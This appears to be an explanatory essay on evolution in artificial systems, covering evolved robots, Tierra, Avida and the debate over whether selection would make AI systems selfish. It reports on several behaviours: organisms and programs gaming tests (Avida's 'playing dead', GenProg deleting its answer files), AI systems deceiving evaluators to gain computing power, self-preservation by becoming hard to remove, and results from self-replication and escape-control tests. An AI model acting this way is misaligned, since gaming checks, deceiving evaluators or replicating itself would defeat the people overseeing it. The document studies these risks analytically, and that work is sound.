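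Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* is a fairly accurate summary, but the word "learn" in its headline is misleading. A robot's connections stayed the same throughout its life, so no individual learned to hide anything. Instead, genomes that produced less light near food became more common in the population.

Biologists can call a signal deceptive because of its effects, without claiming that the signaller means to deceive. In this sense, the word fits the 2007 robots that lit up away from the food, but it fits the 2009 robots less well, because most of them stayed dark beside it. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of how researchers study behaviour in animals and machines, concludes from the Lausanne work that "functionally deceptive behaviour" can emerge at low levels of complexity. A lie in the everyday sense also requires a speaker who knows the truth and wants someone else to believe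 otherwise. These robots had only about 30 connections between their sensors and their motors and lights, too few for such knowledge or intent.

### Tierra and its unplanned parasites

In the Lausanne experiments, software did all the copying. Other researchers have evolved programs that copy themselves, as Stahl attempted in 1960. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) traces the modern work to the computer viruses of the 1980s and to Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's resources. Steen Rasmussen added mutation to the game, but so many mutants were unstable that he could not use it for proper experiments. A year later the biologist Thomas Ray solved this problem with Tierra, a simulated computer whose programming language tolerates mutation better.

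Ray's ancestor program had 80 instructions. It examined itself, reserved memory for an offspring, copied its instructions there, separated from the copy and started again (Ray, 1995). Forty-eight of the instructions did nothing on their own, but in groups of four they served as 12 labels, which the program used to locate its beginning and end and to call its copying procedure.

Tierra did not score its programs, and Ray did not choose which ones survived. A program could gain an advantage only by replicating quickly. Shorter programs take less time to copy, so the programs shrank over the generations.

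Some programs then became shorter than a complete self-copying program could be. Ray had prevented programs from writing in one another's memory, but they could still run one another's code. A program that had lost its own copying procedure could therefore reproduce by using a neighbour's. Ray, who had not written or planned any of these programs, called them parasites, although Fortuna and colleagues prefer "cheaters". In some runs, programs later evolved that could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and new cheats invaded the groups.

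Tierra comes closer to natural selection than the robot experiments, but Ray still controlled the conditions. He wrote the ancestor program and its language, and he decided what programs could do to one another. The parasites could exist only because he let programs run each other's code.

### Avida's digital organisms and the test they evaded

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a similar system called Avida in 1993. Its self-copying programs, known as digital organisms, can earn extra processor time by performing calculations on numbers they receive from their surroundings. The extra time lets them run faster and so reproduce faster. According to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023), an organism copies its genome one instruction at a time, and an error replaces an instruction with a random one. Most errors are harmful,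 but a few enable the organism to perform new calculations.

Researchers decide which calculations earn a reward, so Avida combines natural selection with some human direction. They also decide what harm is possible. For experiments on predators, researchers supplied an attack instruction in Avida's language. An organism that acquires this instruction by mutation can kill a neighbour and take resources from it. Organisms could not kill in this way without it.

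Lehman and colleagues tell how Ofria tried to stop Avida's organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and improvements in speed would have confused the results. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

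The population's speed held steady for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that he had been giving organisms the same input numbers in every test. Mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers had spread. They seemed unable to reproduce in the test, so the system left them alone. In the main population, where they received other numbers, they copied themselves faster than their parents had. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead".

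Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time would have an even chance of looking slow in the test, and could benefit from the calculations later. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

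The system deleted every mutant that looked fast in the test, so the only fast mutants left were those that happened to look slow there. The organisms did not need to be aware of the test. Any such filter favours variants that it cannot detect, provided the hidden trait helps them reproduce. This is probably the clearest case of concealment in these experiments, but it is Ofria's recollection of a problem he ran into, and there are no published measurements of how often it happened.

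### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Selecting by a score can produce the evolutionary equivalent of reward hacking. According to Lehman and colleagues, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, so in 1994 he scored them by their average speed over the ground. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that picked up speed by falling over, and some also somersaulted.

Other cases would look like sabotage if a person were responsible. A system called GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one experiment, it scored each program by how closely the output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With nothing to compare, the test gave perfect scores to that program and every other program in its generation. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and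 so used none.

In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. They then ran an evolutionary search for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open, so that they gripped it. The search kept movements that put the box somewhere new, and it contained no record that anyone had wanted the gripper to stay shut, so the robot was not defying a restriction, though it might look that way to an onlooker.

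Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that experiments go wrong in many kinds of work, but not how often. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. Researchers could usually close the gap once they noticed it. Sims, for instance, gave his creatures time to settle before measuring their speed.

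### Evolved bodies that people had to finish

The Lausanne robots all had the same body, but Lipson and Pollack, in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), evolved bodies and controllers together. As Floreano and Keller describe the method, each genome specified a set of bars and ball joints, motors that could lengthen or shorten, and the artificial neurons that drove them. A simulation scored each machine by how far it moved across a flat surface. After 300 generations, a 3D printer made the best designs in plastic, and the machines moved in the real world.

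HPCwire (2000) reported that the computer received only a list of parts, the physics of the environment and the goal of moving. Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory imagined sending building blocks into space and letting them "evolve themselves".

Lipson and Pollack's machines did not take part in their own reproduction. All the variation and selection happened in a computer, and the printer made only the winning designs. People then had to fit the motors, as the science site Hayadan notes. There was no generation after the printed machines, so it made no difference to the evolution if one broke or performed badly.

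### Why robots do not yet reproduce in the open

In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) argue that robots could in principle reproduce and evolve outside a computer, and describe the obstacles.

The main obstacle to robots reproducing is making their parts. A robot needs motors, sensors, processors and batteries, which come from specialised factories with long supply chains. In 2012 several groups had printers or robots that could reproduce some of their own structure, but Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk judged that none could reproduce complex functional parts. The workshops that Eiben and other colleagues described in 2021 still relied on ready-made components.

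Assembly is easier if people supply the difficult parts. Several projects have built modular robots, which join ready-made units into larger bodies. The units fit together in many ways, so the robots can vary, but their population can grow only as long as someone keeps delivering units.

Other researchers keep the same robots throughout an experiment and evolve only their controllers. The robots share an environment and pass controllers to one another, so more successful controllers replace less successful ones. Controllers can meet all four conditions for selection in this way.

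Energy is another difficulty. In the Lausanne recharging experiment, the battery was simulated and refilled the moment a robot crossed the patch. A robot outside the lab would have to find enough real energy to move, repair itself, gather materials and build another robot.

Trials also take far longer with real machines. Each generation of the 2007 signalling experiment required 1,000 minutes of trials, with 100 groups each completing ten one-minute trials. In a single real arena, 500 generations would take almost a year of continuous running, and the 20 repetitions of one treatment would take about 19 years, excluding time for repairs or building new bodies. Simulation saves most of this time, but evolved behaviour may then depend on errors in the simulated physics. Some of Sims's swimming creatures, for example, reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts because the simulator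 miscalculated the effect of those movements.

Bacteria grow and divide by themselves, which solves the problems of parts, assembly and energy. But Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk point out that it is difficult to make them evolve towards what an engineer wants. Engineers can choose how robots vary and what they are selected for, but have to arrange for the robots to reproduce.

If engineers built robots that reproduced without help, they would lose some of the control that made the earlier experiments easy to manage. A simulation can keep its population at exactly 1,000 because the software creates that many robots each generation. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk warn that with physical robots or bacteria it can be hard to prevent both extinction and a population explosion. Ofria could delete an unwanted organism as soon as his software detected it, but someone would have to go and find an unwanted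 robot.

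## Would natural selection make AI systems selfish?

Natural selection would make AI systems more selfish if selfish systems left more copies than others. People currently decide which systems to copy, and most want obedient ones. Researchers disagree about whether people will keep this control and how reliably people can tell an obedient system from one that only looks obedient.

In this debate, "selfish" can describe a system's behaviour without implying any intention. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers then mate again sooner. The lions are selfish in this sense, although they have no plan to spread their genes. An AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in the same sense. Boudry and Friederich use a much stricter definition,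 which requires a system to value its own survival unconditionally. A system could easily meet Hendrycks's definition and still let people switch it off.

### The case for expecting selfishness

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, draws his conclusion from two premises:

- **Premise:** natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens the safety measures that would hold it back.
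- **Premise:** natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that sometimes favour altruism are unlikely to hold between AI systems and people.
- **Conclusion:** the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He illustrates the effect of competition with an imagined future in which companies give AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and set limits on how to pursue them. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can and can also use illegal methods, so it generally performs better. Other companies copy it, and dishonest software spreads even though none of them intended that.

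Self-preservation could spread in a similar way. Suppose a company has two useful systems, one it can easily switch off and one that runs so much of the business that losing it would be disruptive. The company is more likely to keep the system it depends on. Selection would then favour systems that are hard to remove, whether or not they want to survive.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Language models have abilities that their developers did not plan and do not fully understand, and companies build them anyway because they perform better. This is good evidence that developers will accept less understanding in return for better performance, but weaker evidence that AI systems will be selfish, because a system can be hard to understand without favouring itself.

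His other premise rests on how altruism evolves. Animals mostly help relatives, or others who may return the favour. AI systems are not related to people, and very capable ones might eventually need nothing from people. Hendrycks also argues that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because less scrupulous developers would build selfish ones that outcompeted the altruistic ones.

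But an agent that breaks the law has an advantage only while it gains more than it loses in fines and customers. Laws and customers can change which systems succeed, so whether selection makes AI systems selfish depends largely on who does the selecting and what they reward.

### Selection by people who can see ahead

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition that also covers animal breeding to show that AI systems will evolve, but relies on examples such as lions and parasites, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce, to show that they will become selfish. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves,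 but they think it is decisive for what the population evolves into.

Dog breeders often kill aggressive animals or stop them from breeding, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to treat systems that show signs of deceit or hunger for power the same way. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicts that a system would "soon die out" if it didn't do what people want.

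A market has no single breeder, and competition can produce results that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines that have accidents. The security failures exposed by the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to costly legal settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

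Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in important ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and its designers don't fully understand it. They reply that people bred crops and animals for thousands of years, choosing the results they liked without knowing about DNA or how inheritance worked. Sometimes the breeders got results they had not chosen, such as poisonous varieties of potato.

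In the potato and aviation examples, much depends on people noticing what has gone wrong. A crash is hard to miss, and a poisonous potato makes somebody ill. But an AI system that misleads its evaluators might cause no visible harm for a long time, and their selection would not remove it.

Boudry and Friederich consider this possibility and reply that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. But the digital organisms that evaded Charles Ofria's speed test in Avida did not begin with a motive to hide, which suggests that an argument from selection need not be circular. Selection against visible selfishness could favour hidden selfishness in the same way, if systems varied in how visible their selfishness was and if selfishness helped them to spread.

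Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI and nanotechnology, has pointed out that selection in machine learning favours good performance at a task, and that engineers keep the data and methods that produce it. Animals fear predators because those that didn't tended to die before breeding. A model in training faces no such test, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has likewise argued that machines need not share the survival instincts of evolved creatures. Drexler's point applies best to training. Once companies and users choose between finished systems, whole systems do compete, and their popularity affects how many copies exist.

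### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a warning from two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It describes breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction and set the criteria for success, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment, much as it did among the programs in Tierra. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. This is plausible, since viruses and bacteria do great harm without any intelligence.

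Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, welcomes the distinction, which closely matches the one he and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral populations. But he disputes how close AI has come to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward one. This program takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tests, which are collections of programming problems, and success on them largely determines which agents have offspring.

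In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that animal breeding gives false reassurance about our ability to control AI. Farmers select cattle for traits such as the taste of their milk, which have little to do with how easy the animals are to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in intelligence that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades and now far surpass the best human players, without becoming harder to control.

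The chess example shows that a system can be capable without wanting to escape. It is weaker evidence about how easily people could stop a capable agent that did want to escape, because a chess program's skill is useless outside chess. An agent that can write software and persuade people has skills that would help it evade control.

When anyone can download and modify a model, hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Even if a developer selects for docility, they write, websites may later select the same systems for holding people's attention, and attackers may select them for getting past filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals with no central plan. Because different breeders want different things, he thinks having many of them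 makes it less likely that every AI system will become selfish. He accepts that bad actors could breed harmful systems, but he would blame the breeders, as he would blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes.

On this point the two sides mostly agree about what could happen but disagree about what to call it. A program selected for getting past filters would be equally hard to block whether people or circumstances selected it. The origin matters more for choosing a remedy. A government can prosecute someone who breeds harmful software, but if the software spreads without a breeder, the government has to stop the copying.

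**Imperfect containment.** Müller and colleagues also warn that attempts to eliminate evolving AI would favour the versions best able to evade them, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. As an invented example, suppose each sweep by a security program deletes 99 per cent of ordinary rogue copies but only 90 per cent of a rare resistant kind, and the survivors multiply again before the next sweep. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows tenfold with each sweep, so a kind that starts as one copy in a thousand makes up half the population after three sweeps. A sweep avoids this effect only if it leaves no survivors.

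Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or a deliberate release. He expects a long contest between attackers and defenders to follow, as with computer viruses, rather than the end of the world. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he notes as an exception that human beings drove many large animals to extinction. He also thinks friendly AI systems would help people resist feral ones. The history of computer viruses is less reassuring than it seems, because human programmers wrote nearly all of the viruses' new functions, and defenders have had little practice against programs that evolve new abilities.

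A commenter on his essay gives another reason for reassurance, that AI could become feral but never wild. Feral dogs still behave more like dogs than like wolves, because people bred their ancestors. Feral AI might keep some of its trained docility for the same reason, though nobody knows for how many generations.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry repeated his objections in "Domesticated, not feral", a commentary in the same journal. Müller and colleagues quote his main complaint, that their view of how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime is "overstated". They begin their reply with the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

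They also argue that breeding can go wrong even when people control it, because evaluators have to judge a complicated AI system by its behaviour and may never see its rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would miss the fault 99 times out of 100, but if customers then gave the system 100 million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. This problem seriously weakens the comparison with domestication, and it can arise even if the system hides nothing.

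Müller and colleagues add that deceptive systems could gain influence over people and use it to acquire the ability to copy themselves with variations. They also argue that although the self-copying already seen in tests did not evolve, it makes a move to an ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry also calls the phrase "Wuhan moment" overblown. Müller and colleagues had used it for a sudden outbreak with worldwide effects, but Boudry argues that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant a different similarity, which is that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes.

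Boudry is more convincing about timing, since neither the precautionary principle nor the comparison with Covid-19 shows that a dangerous population of AI systems is close. But the case for precautions doesn't depend on timing. Müller and colleagues, Hendrycks, and Boudry and Friederich all accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for resources without human control. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete".

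Absolute control would be hard while anyone can download and copy a model. Rana and Singh propose narrower rules for the developers of powerful agents. Agents would not be allowed to rent computers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that lets its developer withdraw it, and developers would record which variant came from which. These records would also help settle the scientific dispute by showing which variants leave more descendants.

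### Flattery in numbers

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who predict disaster from AI had not set out their case as a formal model that others could examine. Writing a model makes people state their assumptions, though it can't prove that AI systems will become selfish.

The Price equation from earlier, with its selection and inheritance terms, is a useful start:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

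Hendrycks cites the equation to show, correctly, that Darwinian reasoning applies beyond biology. But the equation holds for any trait, including docility, so it gives no reason to expect selfishness in particular. Whether selection favors selfishness depends on which systems leave more copies.

Suppose that half of a large population of chatbots answer honestly and the other half flatter their users. Users rate flattery slightly higher, so companies make 120 copies of the flattering chatbots for every 100 copies of the honest ones. In this invented example, the flattering variant has a fitness of 1.2 and the honest variant 1.0.

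Let Z be 1 for a flattering chatbot and 0 for an honest one, so that the average of Z is the share of flatterers. The average fitness is 1.1. W is fitness divided by this average, which gives 1.2 / 1.1, or about 1.09, for flatterers. The selection term is

Cov(Z, W) = 0.5 × 1.09 − 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.045

If the copies are exact, the inheritance term is zero, and the share of flatterers rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one round. After ten rounds it is

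1.2¹⁰ / (1.2¹⁰ + 1.0¹⁰) ≈ 0.86

or about 86 per cent. No chatbot has to want anything for this to happen, and neither does any company have to want flattery.

If evaluators learn to recognise flattery and mark it down, its fitness might fall to 0.9. The same calculation then gives flatterers a share of about 26 per cent after ten rounds. Selection operates in both cases, but the outcome depends on what evaluators reward.

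Developers can also change the inheritance term by retraining some flattering copies before releasing the next generation. Suppose users still prefer flattery, so its fitness is back at 1.2. If retraining makes one in twelve of the flattering copies honest in each generation, the two terms cancel and the share of flattering copies stays at 50 per cent. If it makes more than one in six honest, flattery eventually dies out even though users still prefer it.

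This arithmetic clarifies the disagreement between Boudry and Hendrycks. Boudry says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. Hendrycks says that evaluators can only reward answers they believe are right, so they will sometimes reward a false answer that matches their own mistakes. Both could be true, in which case the outcome depends on whether correction is strong enough to outweigh the advantage of misleading people, but neither of them measures these quantities.

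Boudry and Hendrycks interpret some of the same behaviour differently. Boudry sees a chatbot's annoying eagerness to please as a sign of successful domestication, while Hendrycks lists telling users what they want to hear among the harmful traits that selection may favour. A flattering chatbot is tame, but it can still give bad advice.

The example also shows that rising fitness need not be good for people. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In a version for generations that don't overlap and have no mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Here the variance is 0.01, so average fitness rises by 0.01 / 1.1, from 1.100 to about 1.109. Companies now copy the average chatbot more, but a larger share of the chatbots flatter their users.

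### Programs that design their own successors

Fisher's theorem assumes that offspring closely resemble their parents, which may not be true if AI systems redesign themselves. Boudry and Friederich think such systems would plan their own evolution, so selection would be at least as deliberate as it is under human breeders. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) works out how selection would operate in that case.

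DNA mutations are usually small, random and roughly reversible. An AI program, in contrast, might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris, who works at an institute of neurology in London, therefore pictures evolution as an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design, and evolution never returns to an earlier point. Two quantities control what happens:

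- **Design probabilities.** Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n. It depends on how program m works, and people do not control it.
- **Fitness.** fₘ is the amount of computing power that people give to program m's successors. People do control this.

If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the next generation contains

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

For example, suppose a program has a fitness of 2 and designs successor A 70 per cent of the time and successor B 30 per cent. One unit of that program produces 1.4 units of A and 0.6 units of B.

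A program that does well now may have descendants that do badly. To measure long-run success, Harris uses what he calls a lineage exponent. If Zₙ(s) is the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting with one unit of n, the exponent is the limit of

Zₙ(s)^(1/s)

as s becomes very large, where this limit exists. It is the growth factor per generation, averaged in the way that suits repeated multiplication. Imagine a line of programs whose fitness alternates between 1 and 4, and another whose fitness is always 2.2. The alternating line has the higher ordinary average, 2.5. But over ten generations it grows by a factor of 1,024, while the steady line grows by a factor of about 2,656. The exponents are 2 and 2.2, so the steady line eventually takes over.

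A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. Harris shows how this affects a population in a simple case where every program has two possible successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The original program has a fitness of 1. Its successors have fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5, and each later step changes fitness by half as much as the one before. A line that always takes the better branch approaches a fitness of 2. A line that starts with the worse branch can at most approach 1, even if it takes the better branch every time after that. Every line that takes a worse branch even once eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

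Fitness rises in that example because better successors are available, but it doesn't have to rise in general. If every program designs just one successor, and each successor is a little less fit than the last, fitness falls for ever. Selection can't prevent this because there are no alternatives to choose from. Harris admits it would be odd for a capable program to keep designing worse ones, but he thinks a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards later success.

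Harris proves that fitness will rise to the highest level within reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself, so it preserves the fitness the population has already reached. Less fit programs may appear, but the best locked copies outgrow them until almost the whole population is close to the maximum.

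This guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program might be so successful that its descendants far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though many of those descendants are useless. Useless programs could then keep returning in large numbers even as average fitness reached new highs.

### When selection rewards deception

Harris then splits a program's fitness into two parts:

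f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is the computing power a program gets through real capability, and f_D is what it gets by misleading its evaluators. He assumes the two parts evolve independently, so a program can have any combination of them. If the conditions for rising fitness also hold, capability and deception both evolve to their highest reachable levels.

Suppose that capability can add up to 10 units to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. A perfectly capable, honest program has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable, fully deceptive one has 13. In each generation, the deceptive kind grows 1.3 times as much as the honest kind. Only programs with the maximum of both traits can reach 13, so selection favours them in the end.

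This result depends on deception increasing a program's fitness. If evaluators usually catch deceptive programs and give them less computing power, f_D becomes negative for those programs, and the fittest program is honest. Harris also treats deception and capability as independent, so the result doesn't cover deception that makes a program worse at its work. His theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute about domestication, but it does show that if deceiving evaluators increases fitness, improving AI systems' capabilities won't by itself remove the deception.

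High fitness does not guarantee safety either. Harris shows that the expected benefit to people settles at a predictable level if the benefit is a smooth function of fitness and there is a limit to how bad it can get. If a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, a population of almost entirely safe programs may not be safe enough.

The model leaves out much that could matter in practice. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances or adapt to one another, and they do not change their designs in response to what people do. They also can't merge or reuse parts of earlier systems, although developers routinely build AI systems this way. Harris calls the model extremely simplified and his conclusions provisional.

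### Do objective tests solve the problem?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on well-defined computing tasks that a machine can mark, rather than on human judgement. A program can't flatter an automatic marker, so selection would no longer favour programs for misleading people. He acknowledges that selection could still favour reward hacking.

The experiments with digital evolution show how serious that exception is. The GenProg program that deleted the correct answers got its perfect score from an automatic test. Ofria's test used a seemingly objective measure, copying speed, and organisms still evolved to evade it. Automatic tests remove the reward for pleasing a human judge, but they can reward behaviour that appears only during tests. For anyone relying on the result, such behaviour may be as bad as deceiving a person.

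Formal mathematics offers a better test than most. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had produced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, report OpenAI's account that roughly 10,000 agents worked simultaneously for about 88 hours, then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in a language that a computer can check. Persuasive wording has no effect on a proof checker, so if the formal statement matches the original problem, a proof that passes is very strong evidence that the solution is correct. No similar checker can establish that a business plan is honest or that an assistant is trying to serve its user's interests.

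### When AI directs its own evolution

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than living things, partly because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve by design. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release. Lo and Zhao, in a draft dated November 2026, use a mathematical model to compare three ways of adapting after conditions change:

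- **Darwinian evolution.** Individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and the population changes as the more successful ones multiply.
- **Lamarckian evolution.** Individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they have learned. The name comes from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.
- **Agent-directed evolution.** Individuals also create several variants of themselves, test them, and keep the best. They decide how many variants to try.

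In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in any generation. Action *a* succeeds with probability p. Everyone in a family line chooses *a* with the same probability, f. If all members of the line always made the same choice, the whole line would die out the first time that choice failed. The line grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, so that its members spread their bets in proportion to the odds. The growth it loses by using any other value is

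R = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

If *a* succeeds 70 per cent of the time and members choose it 50 per cent of the time, R is about 0.08, so the line typically grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. Lo and Zhao measure the speed of adaptation by how quickly this loss shrinks.

Darwinian evolution can take extremely long if the best behaviour is rare at first, because the few individuals who have it must multiply before it becomes common. Lamarckian evolution removes that delay by letting every individual improve. When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is fastest, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution. Trying more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. Even on the problems that benefit most, going from 10 variants to 100 adds only about as much speed as going from one to 10.

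The ranking depends on agents testing their variants against the right target. Suppose the best value of f is still 0.7, but a faulty test gives 0.4 the highest score. An agent that moves from 0.5 to 0.4 scores better on the test, but its lost growth rises from about 0.08 to 0.18. Trying more variants only gets it to the wrong value sooner. Lo and Zhao conclude that independent checks have to keep up with AI systems that improve themselves. This danger doesn't depend on selfishness, because an agent could pursue the wrong target by following the test that people gave it.

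Natural selection can eventually correct the error in their model, though perhaps slowly, because lines that behave badly in the real environment grow less, regardless of their test scores. But it corrects behaviour only towards whatever makes a line grow. That would help people if the AI systems that served them best also multiplied fastest, and Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether they would.

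## Are today's AI systems evolving outside human control?

As of October 2026, AI systems do not appear to be evolving outside human control. They vary, later versions inherit much from earlier ones, and some spread far more widely than others. But people still decide which ones to copy. In tests, some systems have copied themselves when researchers told them to and supplied most of what they needed. Other agents have rewritten their own notes and working methods, and some became less safe as a result.

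According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a popular account of the warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. They do in a loose sense, but so do cars. Whether AI is evolving outside human control depends on who copies the systems and who chooses which versions to keep.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

A working copy of an AI agent needs the model's weights, the program that runs the agent, and a computer powerful enough for both. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems built from language models that anyone can download. They told each system to replicate itself and gave it ten trials. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running on a second machine and answered a greeting.

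Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once, and the best two succeeded in seven trials out of ten. One system with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Systems that did better on general tests of ability tended to copy themselves more often.

The researchers supplied much of what a system would have to find for itself outside a laboratory. They gave the system login details for the second machine, which had a suitable processor and basic software, and access to its own weights and program files. The system still had to work out the steps and deal with problems such as missing software without human help, but it did not have to pay for a computer or hide from anyone.

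Pan and colleagues used downloadable models because the weights of a commercial chatbot normally stay on its company's servers. An agent could copy the program that sends requests to such a model, but the original and the copy would both stop working if the company switched the model off. To reproduce independently, the agent would have to obtain the weights.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, published *RepliBench*, which separately tests the abilities an AI system would need to replicate itself. The tests cover obtaining the system's weights, getting money or computers, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running without people regaining control. They take place in an isolated environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

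The best of seven models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when the institute used the hardest versions. This sounds more reliable than it is, because the score counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works. If a model succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

or 52 per cent. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use.

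Later models did better. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives the best model of early 2023 a success rate below 5 per cent on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, and two models from summer 2025 a rate above 60 per cent. The newer models were good at obtaining computers and money, but they struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines.

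To copy itself in the real world, a system would have to complete these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and it had an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help AI systems escape control. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it examined on the subject pointed in opposite directions. This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that replication is unlikely. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the rating suggests, because Pan's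 systems received a machine and their own weights, while RepliBench tests whether a model could get such resources for itself.

All these tests used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that systems in ordinary use did not consistently show the abilities needed to escape control, and that in laboratories they usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

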